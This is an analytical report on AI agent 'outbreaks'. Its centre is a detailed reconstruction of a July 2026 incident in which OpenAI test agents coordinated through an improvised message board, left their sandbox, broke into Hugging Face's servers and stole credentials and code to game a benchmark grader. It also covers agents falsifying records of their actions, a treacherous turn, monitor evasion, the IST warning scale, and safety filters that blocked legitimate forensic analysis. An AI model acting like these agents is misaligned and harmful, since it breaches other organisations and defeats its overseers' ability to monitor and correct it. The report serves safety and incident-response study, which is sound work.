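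Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new method affects the world only after people have built products with it and organisations have rearranged their work around it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Industries in which mistakes can kill people adopt new technology especially slowly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will control few power stations or hospitals for a long time, which limits the damage an outbreak could do. Slow adoption in these industries does less to prevent an outbreak from starting, because AI companies adopt their own products quickly. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025.

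Steady improvement at the individual steps of an attack can also cause an abrupt rise in how often the whole attack works. Suppose an attack has nine steps, all of which must succeed, and each has the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 60 per cent, the whole attack works about once in 100 attempts. At 80 per cent it works about 13 times in 100, and at 95 per cent about 63 times. Testers who run the whole attack 20 times when the model is at 60 per cent have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no successes, in which case they might reasonably report that the model can't carry it out. If a thousand agents then made one attempt each, about ten would succeed. Testing each step separately would give earlier warning, if the testers know which steps matter.

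A more troubling possibility is that an AI behaves well while misbehaviour would get it corrected or shut down, and turns against its developers only once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Good behaviour before then would not show that the AI was safe, and repeated testing could make people overconfident. To carry out a treacherous turn, the AI would need a lasting goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes, the ability to judge when it could get away with acting on it, and the self-control to wait.

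Current agents seem to fall short of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence from early 2026 that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It would also have known of none if agents had concealed such action successfully, but it found them distinctly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. For now, that makes it less likely that they are hiding such plans, but it will become less reassuring as they improve at those skills.

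### A scale for warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for military attacks. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* distinguishes an indicator, a kind of behaviour that could precede loss of control, from an indication, a documented case of it. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. IST also defines five warning levels above level 0, which is normal.

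| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
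| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents broke into another company's systems, coordinated with one another and tried to tamper with records of their actions, which suggests level 4. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that standard, the attack might count as level 3. Officials who used the scale to decide when to intervene would first have to settle which level applies.

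IST expects people to lose control gradually, with small failures accumulating before a sudden collapse. The scale is most useful if that is right and people have enough time to react between levels. The scale includes no estimate of how long each level might last. In a treacherous turn, observers could see level 1 and then level 5, without seeing the levels in between.

### What METR found before July

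METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment would be an outbreak, or the beginning of one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR then asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

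METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring", according to its report as quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026).

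To test the safeguards directly, a METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models still work through hard problems in ordinary language, and as long as they do, a company that monitors this reasoning has a considerable advantage in catching misbehavior.

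The forecast was right about the direction. Less than eight weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The report's evidence was older, from an assessment METR had carried out in February and March. OpenAI could not have learned from the report which test would go wrong or when, but the report gave all four companies reason to watch their internal agents more closely. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that other signals had been accumulating since April.

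### Was July the last warning shot?

A warning shot is a limited incident that reveals a danger before it causes a catastrophe. OpenAI itself used the term for the July attack. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the attack has still not had the attention it deserves.

Ajeya Cotra, interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a co-author of an independent investigation into the attack, thinks the attack may be the last clear warning people get. She argued in August 2026 that the agents had been trying to fool an automated scorer and had made little effort to hide from people, though they could easily have tried. She expected that within about six months, leading agents would be capable of a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Such a deployment could weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models as they arrived,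 so the next serious outbreak might stay hidden until people could no longer stop it. Cotra did not predict that a takeover would happen within those six months.

The opposing view is that people will see many small failures and learn from each. METR's own proposals partly rely on this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to record all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, including how training produced the behaviour, an approach much like the one that made aviation safer.

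But people can learn from an incident only after they notice it. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reviews the cases that companies and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in the summer of 2026. Detecting the behaviour took at least several days in every case, and weeks or months in some, so a second incident can easily begin before anyone knows about the first. Investigations also take time. The independent report on the July attack appeared in late August, about six weeks after the event. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it grows by some 40 per cent in six weeks, so developers may be applying the lessons to considerably more capable agents.

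One of the institute's cases supports part of Cotra's argument. An agent used fake identities to persuade a real person to approve malicious code, and when someone else raised the alarm, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It was hiding from people, which the July agents had mostly not tried to do, but it was caught and so provided another warning. July would be the last clear warning only if every later outbreak stayed hidden or was catastrophic at once. That seems unlikely in the near term with thousands of agents of uneven ability, because a single clumsy agent could expose the rest. More warnings will probably come, though they may be harder to interpret and leave less time to act.

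A count of incidents won't show who is right. Suppose agents misbehave 40 times in one month and monitors catch half the cases. If agents misbehave 80 times in a later month and monitors catch a quarter, the company counts 20 incidents both times and may conclude that nothing has changed. Training can mislead people in a similar way if it removes the misbehaviour that monitors catch and leaves the rest, a possibility that METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks developers to examine. Companies could find out how much they are missing by regularly running an exercise like the one at Anthropic, in which someone they trust misbehaves on purpose and they record how often and how quickly the monitors catch it.

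## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about response time?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly people caught misbehaving agents in a real incident. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers over a weekend, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, after about two days. OpenAI did not learn that the agents were its own until 20 July. On 29 July it was still finding and shutting down versions of the model behind the attack. Its staff had seen signs of trouble as early as May.

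OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many of these events to the minute. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions by the agents, in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, which excluded the company's own response, and the three researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have therefore checked much of what the agents did, but the dates of OpenAI's missed signals and of its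 response come only from the company. All times below are in UTC.

### Signals from April to early July

OpenAI ran the agents in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. Many had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a package server inside the company. On 20 April an agent wrote its own file to this server, the first known time that any had done so. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking whether another agent had it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board, which OpenAI had never intended.

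On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. The same day, other agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. This was 46 days before agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. At around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the message-board activity and the prohibited internet access, but OpenAI's report describes no action that followed. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face's site was connected with the July attack.

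If OpenAI had closed the message board in May, the model that drove most of the July attack might have behaved differently. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training this new, highly persistent model on 11 June, with access to the package server and the messages there. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly shared information that they should have kept to themselves, and that training had reinforced their use of improvised channels.

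Agents gained administrator rights on the package server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, a Saturday. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation based on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark. They also saw that agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason, but the staff may have mistaken an alarming result for a normal one, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

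The agents kept their administrator rights for about nine days. Late on 4 July, their heavy use of the server made it fail. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the server. They opened a security incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They also withdrew the login many agents had shared and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

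The repair was fast, but it fixed only one flaw and did not change the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. The people who responded on 27 June had known about the board for more than a week. At 00:06 on 8 July, no more than about a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were on the internet again.

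### The attack from 8 to 13 July

The new evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that over 50 agents discovered the main board and sent more than a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

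Many more agents joined the outbreak because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, unaware of what they would find. The agents did not copy themselves. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. OpenAI could therefore have slowed the outbreak's growth just by postponing the next batch.

The table gives a timeline of the attack itself. Most of the times come from OpenAI. The times for 9 July, administrator access and the last action come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted by Schneier or summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

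| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wed 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| Wed 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board |
| Thu 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| Fri 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working logins belonging to Hugging Face users |
| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| Sat 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
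| Sat 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers) |
| Sun 12 July, early | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| Mon 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| Mon 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face has cut access |

The agents spent most of the first three days looking for a way in, and moved much faster once they had one. They obtained Hugging Face's own credentials at 04:38 on Saturday and had posted them on the message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on a single server to administrator access across several clusters. In Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised by noze, this took about six and a half hours. OpenAI may be counting up to a later step, at which the agents also controlled underlying machines. Even with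 the logs, the companies also disagree by hours about when parts of the outbreak began. For example, Hugging Face's account has agents running commands on an outside machine from 04:01 on 9 July, and OpenAI's has them doing so from 08:30.

About 44 per cent of the actions that Hugging Face recovered, 7,677 in all, took place on the Saturday. The daily count fell to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Wijk and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Many agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that the researchers identified, and the remaining agents had found little that helped with their test. The researchers do not know why so many runs ended at once, and no account explains it or mentions a deliberate stop.

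Activity halved on Sunday, but the agents copied a 731-megabyte private dataset that day and reached Hugging Face's private source code early on Monday. Fewer agents could do more damage because they already had the access that the larger group had gained on Saturday. A responder who saw the drop in activity might have wrongly concluded that the worst was over.

### When Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" but gives no exact time. The security team must have noticed before 14:14 on Monday, when the last recorded action took place, because it had already cut network access by then. If "this week" began on Monday, the team noticed between about 32 and 46 hours after the agents ran their first command, and cut access no more than about 14 hours after noticing. If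 staff had already seen something on Sunday, they noticed sooner and took longer to cut access. Either way, at most about 46 hours passed between the first command and the cut. Measured from the first loss of internal data, the limit is about 58 hours. This fits the company's own figure of "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

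According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the priority of the alerts as they should have. Hugging Face says an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts finally exposed the intrusion by linking several of them. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that signals did not reach responders that quickly over the weekend of the attack.

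The response stopped the agents' access to Hugging Face on 13 July, as Wijk and colleagues confirmed from the transcripts. Hugging Face also closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It later reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the benchmark or a related one. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

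By then, some of the loss was permanent. Hugging Face could replace a stolen password, but it could not undo the agents' download of private code repositories, of which OpenAI counted four. The downloads began at 00:50 on Monday, less than 33 hours after the first command. A team that started work on Monday morning would have been too late to keep the code private, but still in time to prevent further intrusion. The time available to respond therefore depended on the kind of harm.

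Hugging Face also could not stop the agents themselves. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and on 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. At that point, neither company had connected the attack with OpenAI's tests.

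Hugging Face had contained the outbreak on its own servers, but material the agents had used to regain administrator rights on 13 July remained on the package server at OpenAI. Six days later, on 19 July, agents based on another unreleased model found this material in a separate evaluation and used it to become administrators themselves.

This second wave set off the alert that led OpenAI to find out what had happened. The alert, for unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems, came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July (05:03 in San Francisco, where the company is based). Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents took control of one of the underlying machines, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 17:34, agents also solved one of the hacking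 tasks that OpenAI had actually set them.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled the parts of the package server that the agents had used for messages. They also found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its investigators had also come across the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI had written about what looked like a separate problem, and learned from the reply that its own agents were probably the attackers. It announced this on 21 July.

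Shutting everything down took longer. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and at first cut off all outbound network access for the research environment. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family and locked away its weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it, which suggests that the earlier shutdown had not covered everything. It then found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that had been in occasional use, and shut it down on 29 July. Both companies were still working out what had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face corrected its account that same day to make clear that the agents had hacked only a customer's unsecured service running on the cloud provider it had named, not the provider itself.

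### How long each stage took

The table matches these intervals to the four stages of a response. An interval's length is a range or an approximation where a source gives only a date.

| Interval | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: first command to access cut | at most 46 hours | all four, up to first containment |
| OpenAI: agents on the internet to alert | 11 days 12 hours | noticing |
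| OpenAI: first command at Hugging Face to alert | 7 days 20 hours | noticing |
| OpenAI: alert to link with Hugging Face | 12 to 36 hours | understanding |
| OpenAI: alert to first runs being stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes | initial understanding, deciding |
| OpenAI: first runs being stopped to reported shutdown | about 4 days | acting |
| OpenAI: first runs being stopped to shutdown of the last checkpoint | about 10 days | acting |

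OpenAI began stopping runs 193.5 hours after the first command at Hugging Face, and 97 per cent of that time passed before OpenAI received an alert. Acting the moment the alert arrived would have saved only five and a half hours. Those hours mattered for OpenAI's own systems but not for Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion almost six days before the alert.

The stages also overlapped, as OpenAI began stopping the evaluation before it knew about the connection with Hugging Face. Waiting until it understood the whole incident would have given the agents at least another six hours. The time of the decision has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 5 hours and 34 minutes was spent investigating and how much was spent getting approval or finding the right controls.

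The response took about 18 days from the first command if it counts as complete only when the last checkpoint was off, and more than half of that time was spent acting. Nothing indicates that the last checkpoint did any harm. But if the agents in an outbreak were trying to survive, one forgotten version might be enough to restart it, so delays at the end of the response could matter as much as delays at the beginning.

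The 97 per cent also depends on starting the clock on 11 July, which leaves out the earlier warnings. In May, people noticed a warning, but it seems to have led to no action. By 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server, people able to act knew that agents were misusing it. The responders understood part of the problem, and the on-call staff could apparently have had the evaluation stopped. They decided against it two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. On 5 July, responders acted within hours but did not understand the problem well enough to keep it from coming back.

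Slow detection explains why OpenAI failed to stop the attack in progress, but not why the attack could happen at all. OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' written reasoning, and estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate when it already knew what to look for. The alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the agents, which the on-call staff did not do on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within half an hour, which would probably have changed the outcome in June.

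Much of this happened at weekends, which may be more than coincidence. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, the incident of 5 July on the Sunday after Independence Day, and the alert of 19 July on another Sunday. The agents also entered Hugging Face on a Saturday. There is no sign that the agents chose these days, but they worked through them, while the people responsible for stopping them may not have been at work.

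### Agents that wanted a test score

The agents attacked Hugging Face to do better in a test. Hugging Face and OpenAI believe the agents were trying to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, because many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. On either account, the agents had little reason to hold on to Hugging Face's servers once the servers stopped being useful for the test.

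The agents showed little interest in their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own chances of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the others. OpenAI's list of key events includes no attempt to move model weights to outside machines. Agents trying to survive might have used Saturday night to set up hidden access and copies elsewhere, and cutting the connection on Monday might then have done much less. Hugging Face's 46 hours were enough against agents that had mostly stopped or lost interest by then, but they don't show how long defenders would have against agents that kept going.

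Defenders might also take longer to notice another attack. Cotra pointed out that these agents hid from the scorer but seldom from people. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified records of their actions, at least in small trials, but they still left thousands of actions for Hugging Face to find. More careful agents would probably have set off fewer alerts. They might also have moved more slowly, because the attack relied on hundreds of agents openly sharing whatever they found, so stealth would not necessarily have left the defenders worse off overall.

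The attack took place under unusual conditions, which may make similar behaviour look more common than it is. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, and the main model was a research prototype that it never meant to release. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave its agents the software and instructions from its coding product and found that their tendency to break into infrastructure beyond their task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. These results concern how often such an outbreak might start, not how quickly people would respond to one.

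One incident also cannot establish a typical response time. Both companies employ AI specialists and could examine the attack with their own AI models, which a hospital or a small business probably could not. The sample is also biased, because a detection lag can be measured only in outbreaks that somebody eventually detects. OpenAI traced its agents to Hugging Face after a second group of agents set off an alarm on OpenAI's own systems. Without that second group, the lag would have been longer by an unknown amount.

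## How long does it take to notice an outbreak and understand it?

Responders to an outbreak have to find out whether something is wrong, whether an AI is behind it, whose AI it is, and how far it has gone. Each answer tends to take longer than the one before because it needs more evidence from more places. A single odd login can show that something is wrong, but responders need to see enough of the intruder's actions to make out a pattern before they can recognise it as an AI. They usually need information from another organisation to find its owner. They have to check every system it could have reached, including those where they expect to find nothing, to establish how far it has gone.

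In the July attack on Hugging Face, the answers came in that order. The table shows the time elapsed since the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server, on 11 July.

| Question | Who had an answer, and when | Time since the first command |
|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | Hugging Face, by 13 July | at most 46 hours |
| Is an AI behind it? | Hugging Face, by 16 July | at most about 5 days |
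| Whose AI is it? | Both companies, on 20 July | 8 to 9 days |
| How far has it gone? | OpenAI was still finding versions of the model on 29 July | at least 17 days |

A developer may get the answers in a different order. When OpenAI's staff looked into the alert of 27 June, they soon knew that the agents were the company's own, but not how much the agents had already taken over.

### Intruders who stay for weeks

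The best-known industry figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). In the cases the security firm investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed in a network for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Both figures are higher than the 10 days that Air and colleagues compared with their replication times. The median was 122 days for espionage groups and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities.

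These figures cover only targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated. They leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, and probably those that companies dealt with themselves within the hour. The median also depends on the mix of cases. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the attackers that Mandiant tracked in 2025, twice their share in 2024, so the median could have risen even if every victim had become better at noticing intrusions.

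Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so its figures describe human intruders. In 14 per cent of all cases, and 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, since blackmailers must make contact to get paid. Excluding these cases, victims discovered about 60 per cent of intrusions themselves and learned of the rest from outsiders. AI agents looking for clues about a test have no reason to contact the victim, so 14 days may be too optimistic for an outbreak that nobody announces. But hundreds of agents working at once can be far more conspicuous than a careful spy, and Hugging Face noticed them within two days.

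The hypothetical outbreak with 20,000 machines within reach spreads to almost all of them in a week. The typical detection lag of fourteen days would be much too slow, because a company would find the outbreak about a week after it had stopped growing.

The date on which a company announces an incident is a poor guide to how long the company took to detect it. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported, with the earliest breach in April, three to four months before. In September, Google confirmed a case from May, three to five months before. These intervals are only upper limits on the detection lag. A company might discover an incident on its second day, when it could still stop the agents early, and then investigate for three months. Or it might discover the incident in the week of the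 announcement. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published within days of finding out, so their announcement dates are close to their detection dates. But Transformer's review of that summer's cases found that some had gone undetected for weeks or months.

### Recognising an AI

In its first public statement, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of agents. The company had seen many thousands of actions across a large number of short-lived computing environments, and signs that the system was built on a tool for security research.

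Speed alone would have been weak evidence, because human criminals also automate their work. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and passing the access on to others. According to Mandiant, the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *Signals in the Noise* lists 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave. Activity at an inhuman pace is the only one it rates as low-value, because such a pace is easy to imitate.

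The 14 experts interviewed had more confidence in signs such as doing far more than a task requires, or using the skills of a state hacking group for a trivial purpose. The July attack, in which agents took over production servers for a test score, fits the second sign well. But Hugging Face could see how odd this was only after it had worked out what the agents had opened, so it had to know part of the attack's extent before it could use the sign.

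Responders who recognise an AI must also work out whether a person is directing it. On 16 July, Hugging Face was considering whether the attacker had got a commercial model to ignore its rules or was using an open-weight model that had none. Neither explanation was right, and nobody had ordered the attack. Fortune reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agents were mapping out what they could do and weren't trying to break things. In the first hours, that would be hard to distinguish from a spy's reconnaissance.

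### Finding its owner

Neither company had enough evidence on its own to identify the agents' owner. The agents did much of their work through other companies' services, so the addresses in Hugging Face's logs generally did not lead back to OpenAI. A few traces did lead there. Wijk and colleagues found that on 10 July, before the agents broke in, Hugging Face's site had rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so requests from its servers would not have stood out without some other reason to check them. The companies made the connection only on 20 July, when the same stolen credentials turned up in both investigations.

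Even then, they knew only which company was involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Wijk and colleagues later established that the unreleased model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, so shutting down only the model the public knew about would have stopped about one agent in twenty.

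Ownership was fairly clear in July, since OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and owned the computers that ran the models. In an outbreak of open-weight copies, one organisation might have trained the model, an unknown person might have started the first copy, and the latest copies might be running on the servers of companies that had never heard of either. Responders would most urgently need to reach those companies, possibly hundreds of them, because only they could switch the copies off.

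A wrong answer about where the AI came from can also do harm. Schneier wrote that it would be an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but could not have ruled out that the model was Chinese. A government under pressure to respond in those four days would have had to either wait or guess whose model it was.

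### Working out how far it went

Hugging Face had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. The company instead gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

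Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own hardware. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to test such a model before they need it. A small firm may not own the hardware, and would then have to rent some during an emergency or read the log by hand.

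Hugging Face read the log quickly, but three days after cutting the agents off, it was still checking whether they had reached any data belonging to partners or customers. A complete answer requires records of everything the intruders might have done, and those records may no longer exist. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, notes that some intrusions last nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90. The records of a fast outbreak can also be gone if people discover it late. For example, a company that keeps logs for 90 days and starts investigating on 30 July would have no record of a breach in April.

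Repairs can destroy evidence too. Mandiant warns that an ordinary restart of some network devices may erase evidence investigators need. When OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage, so investigators could still examine it after the rebuild.

The independent investigators had much more to read than Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They worked with about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average transcript were one million tokens, a person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read all the transcripts. AI agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits provided by OpenAI. Most victims of an outbreak could not spend that much to understand it.

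Each return visit changed the researchers' understanding considerably. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known steps of the intrusion. A search like that is likely to miss any part of the attack that nobody has recognised yet. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board for any purpose. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random, searched for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Responders could use the same check during an outbreak. If they cannot trace a random sample of suspicious actions to machines they already know about, there are more machines to find. Even a good sample leaves some doubt, though, because records can be incomplete or unreliable, as some were in the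 July case.

Explaining why the agents behaved as they did takes longer still. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, including finding which parts of the training produced the behaviour, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. In an outbreak that lasts only days, responders will have to contain agents whose behaviour they can't yet explain.

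### When AI reads the evidence

AI analysts made the six-day investigation possible, but Wijk and colleagues do not fully trust the results. The analysts made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. They tended to take the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its deceptions look more innocent. The researchers think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had that much time.

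The analysts also had a kind of conflict of interest, because they were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Hugging Face avoided this problem by luck. It used GLM-5.2 because other models had refused the work, and it didn't know at the time which model had attacked it. A team could keep models from two unrelated developers ready and have one check the other, although both might miss the same thing.

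Mistakes matter more when AI sorts alerts during an outbreak (triage) than when it helps investigate afterwards, because an investigator can correct a misreading a month later, while an alert that the AI dismisses may never reach a person. The intruders could also try to fool the AI. OpenAI found that some of its agents had produced output designed to fool the automatic grader of their test, and similar agents might do the same to an AI that sorts alerts if they knew about it.

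People can limit these risks by checking a random sample of the alerts the AI dismisses. If they read 300 and find that none were real, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the dismissed alerts were real. That is reassuring about ordinary intrusions, but a company whose AI dismisses 10,000 alerts a week could still be missing up to 100 real ones, and one of those could be the start of an outbreak. Giving up on AI triage would be worse for most companies, since an AI-assisted system linked the signals at Hugging Face when people had not.

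### What outsiders could see

Governments, researchers and journalists would like to spot an outbreak without relying on the company responsible. *Signals in the Noise* examines how well they could do this with open sources, meaning information that anyone can lawfully collect. The easiest evidence to gather is the conversations that users post online when an AI has deceived or defied them. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. Observers could also compare what an AI tells its operators with what it does.

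The researchers consider network traffic to the companies that run leading models the most reliable place to look for an outbreak. An agent can operate from almost anywhere, but one that depends on a leading model has to send every step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud providers. A sudden rise in this traffic from an unexpected place could reveal one. However, the providers see the traffic much better than the public does, and an agent that runs its model on local hardware doesn't produce any.

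These methods would probably have revealed little about the July attack. The main model was unreleased, so the public had no conversations with it to post. Its agents ran inside OpenAI, where traffic between an agent and its model would not have looked unusual to outsiders. But from 9 to 13 July, the agents stored files in a public account at another company, and they passed commands and results through a dataset on Hugging Face's site that was public at the time. An observer who found either might have realised that something was wrong, though probably not that OpenAI's models were responsible.

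The observer would also have had to be quick. The agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access in one Saturday. Someone who checked the public traces every morning could have found nothing on Saturday and been too late on Sunday. Analysts who work with open sources usually need to find a trace, confirm it, connect it with others and persuade somebody to act, and each step can take a person longer than the agents needed for the whole escalation. AI could search faster, but outsiders would be less likely to catch its mistakes because they cannot compare its conclusions with a company's internal logs. Outsiders might also raise many false alarms.

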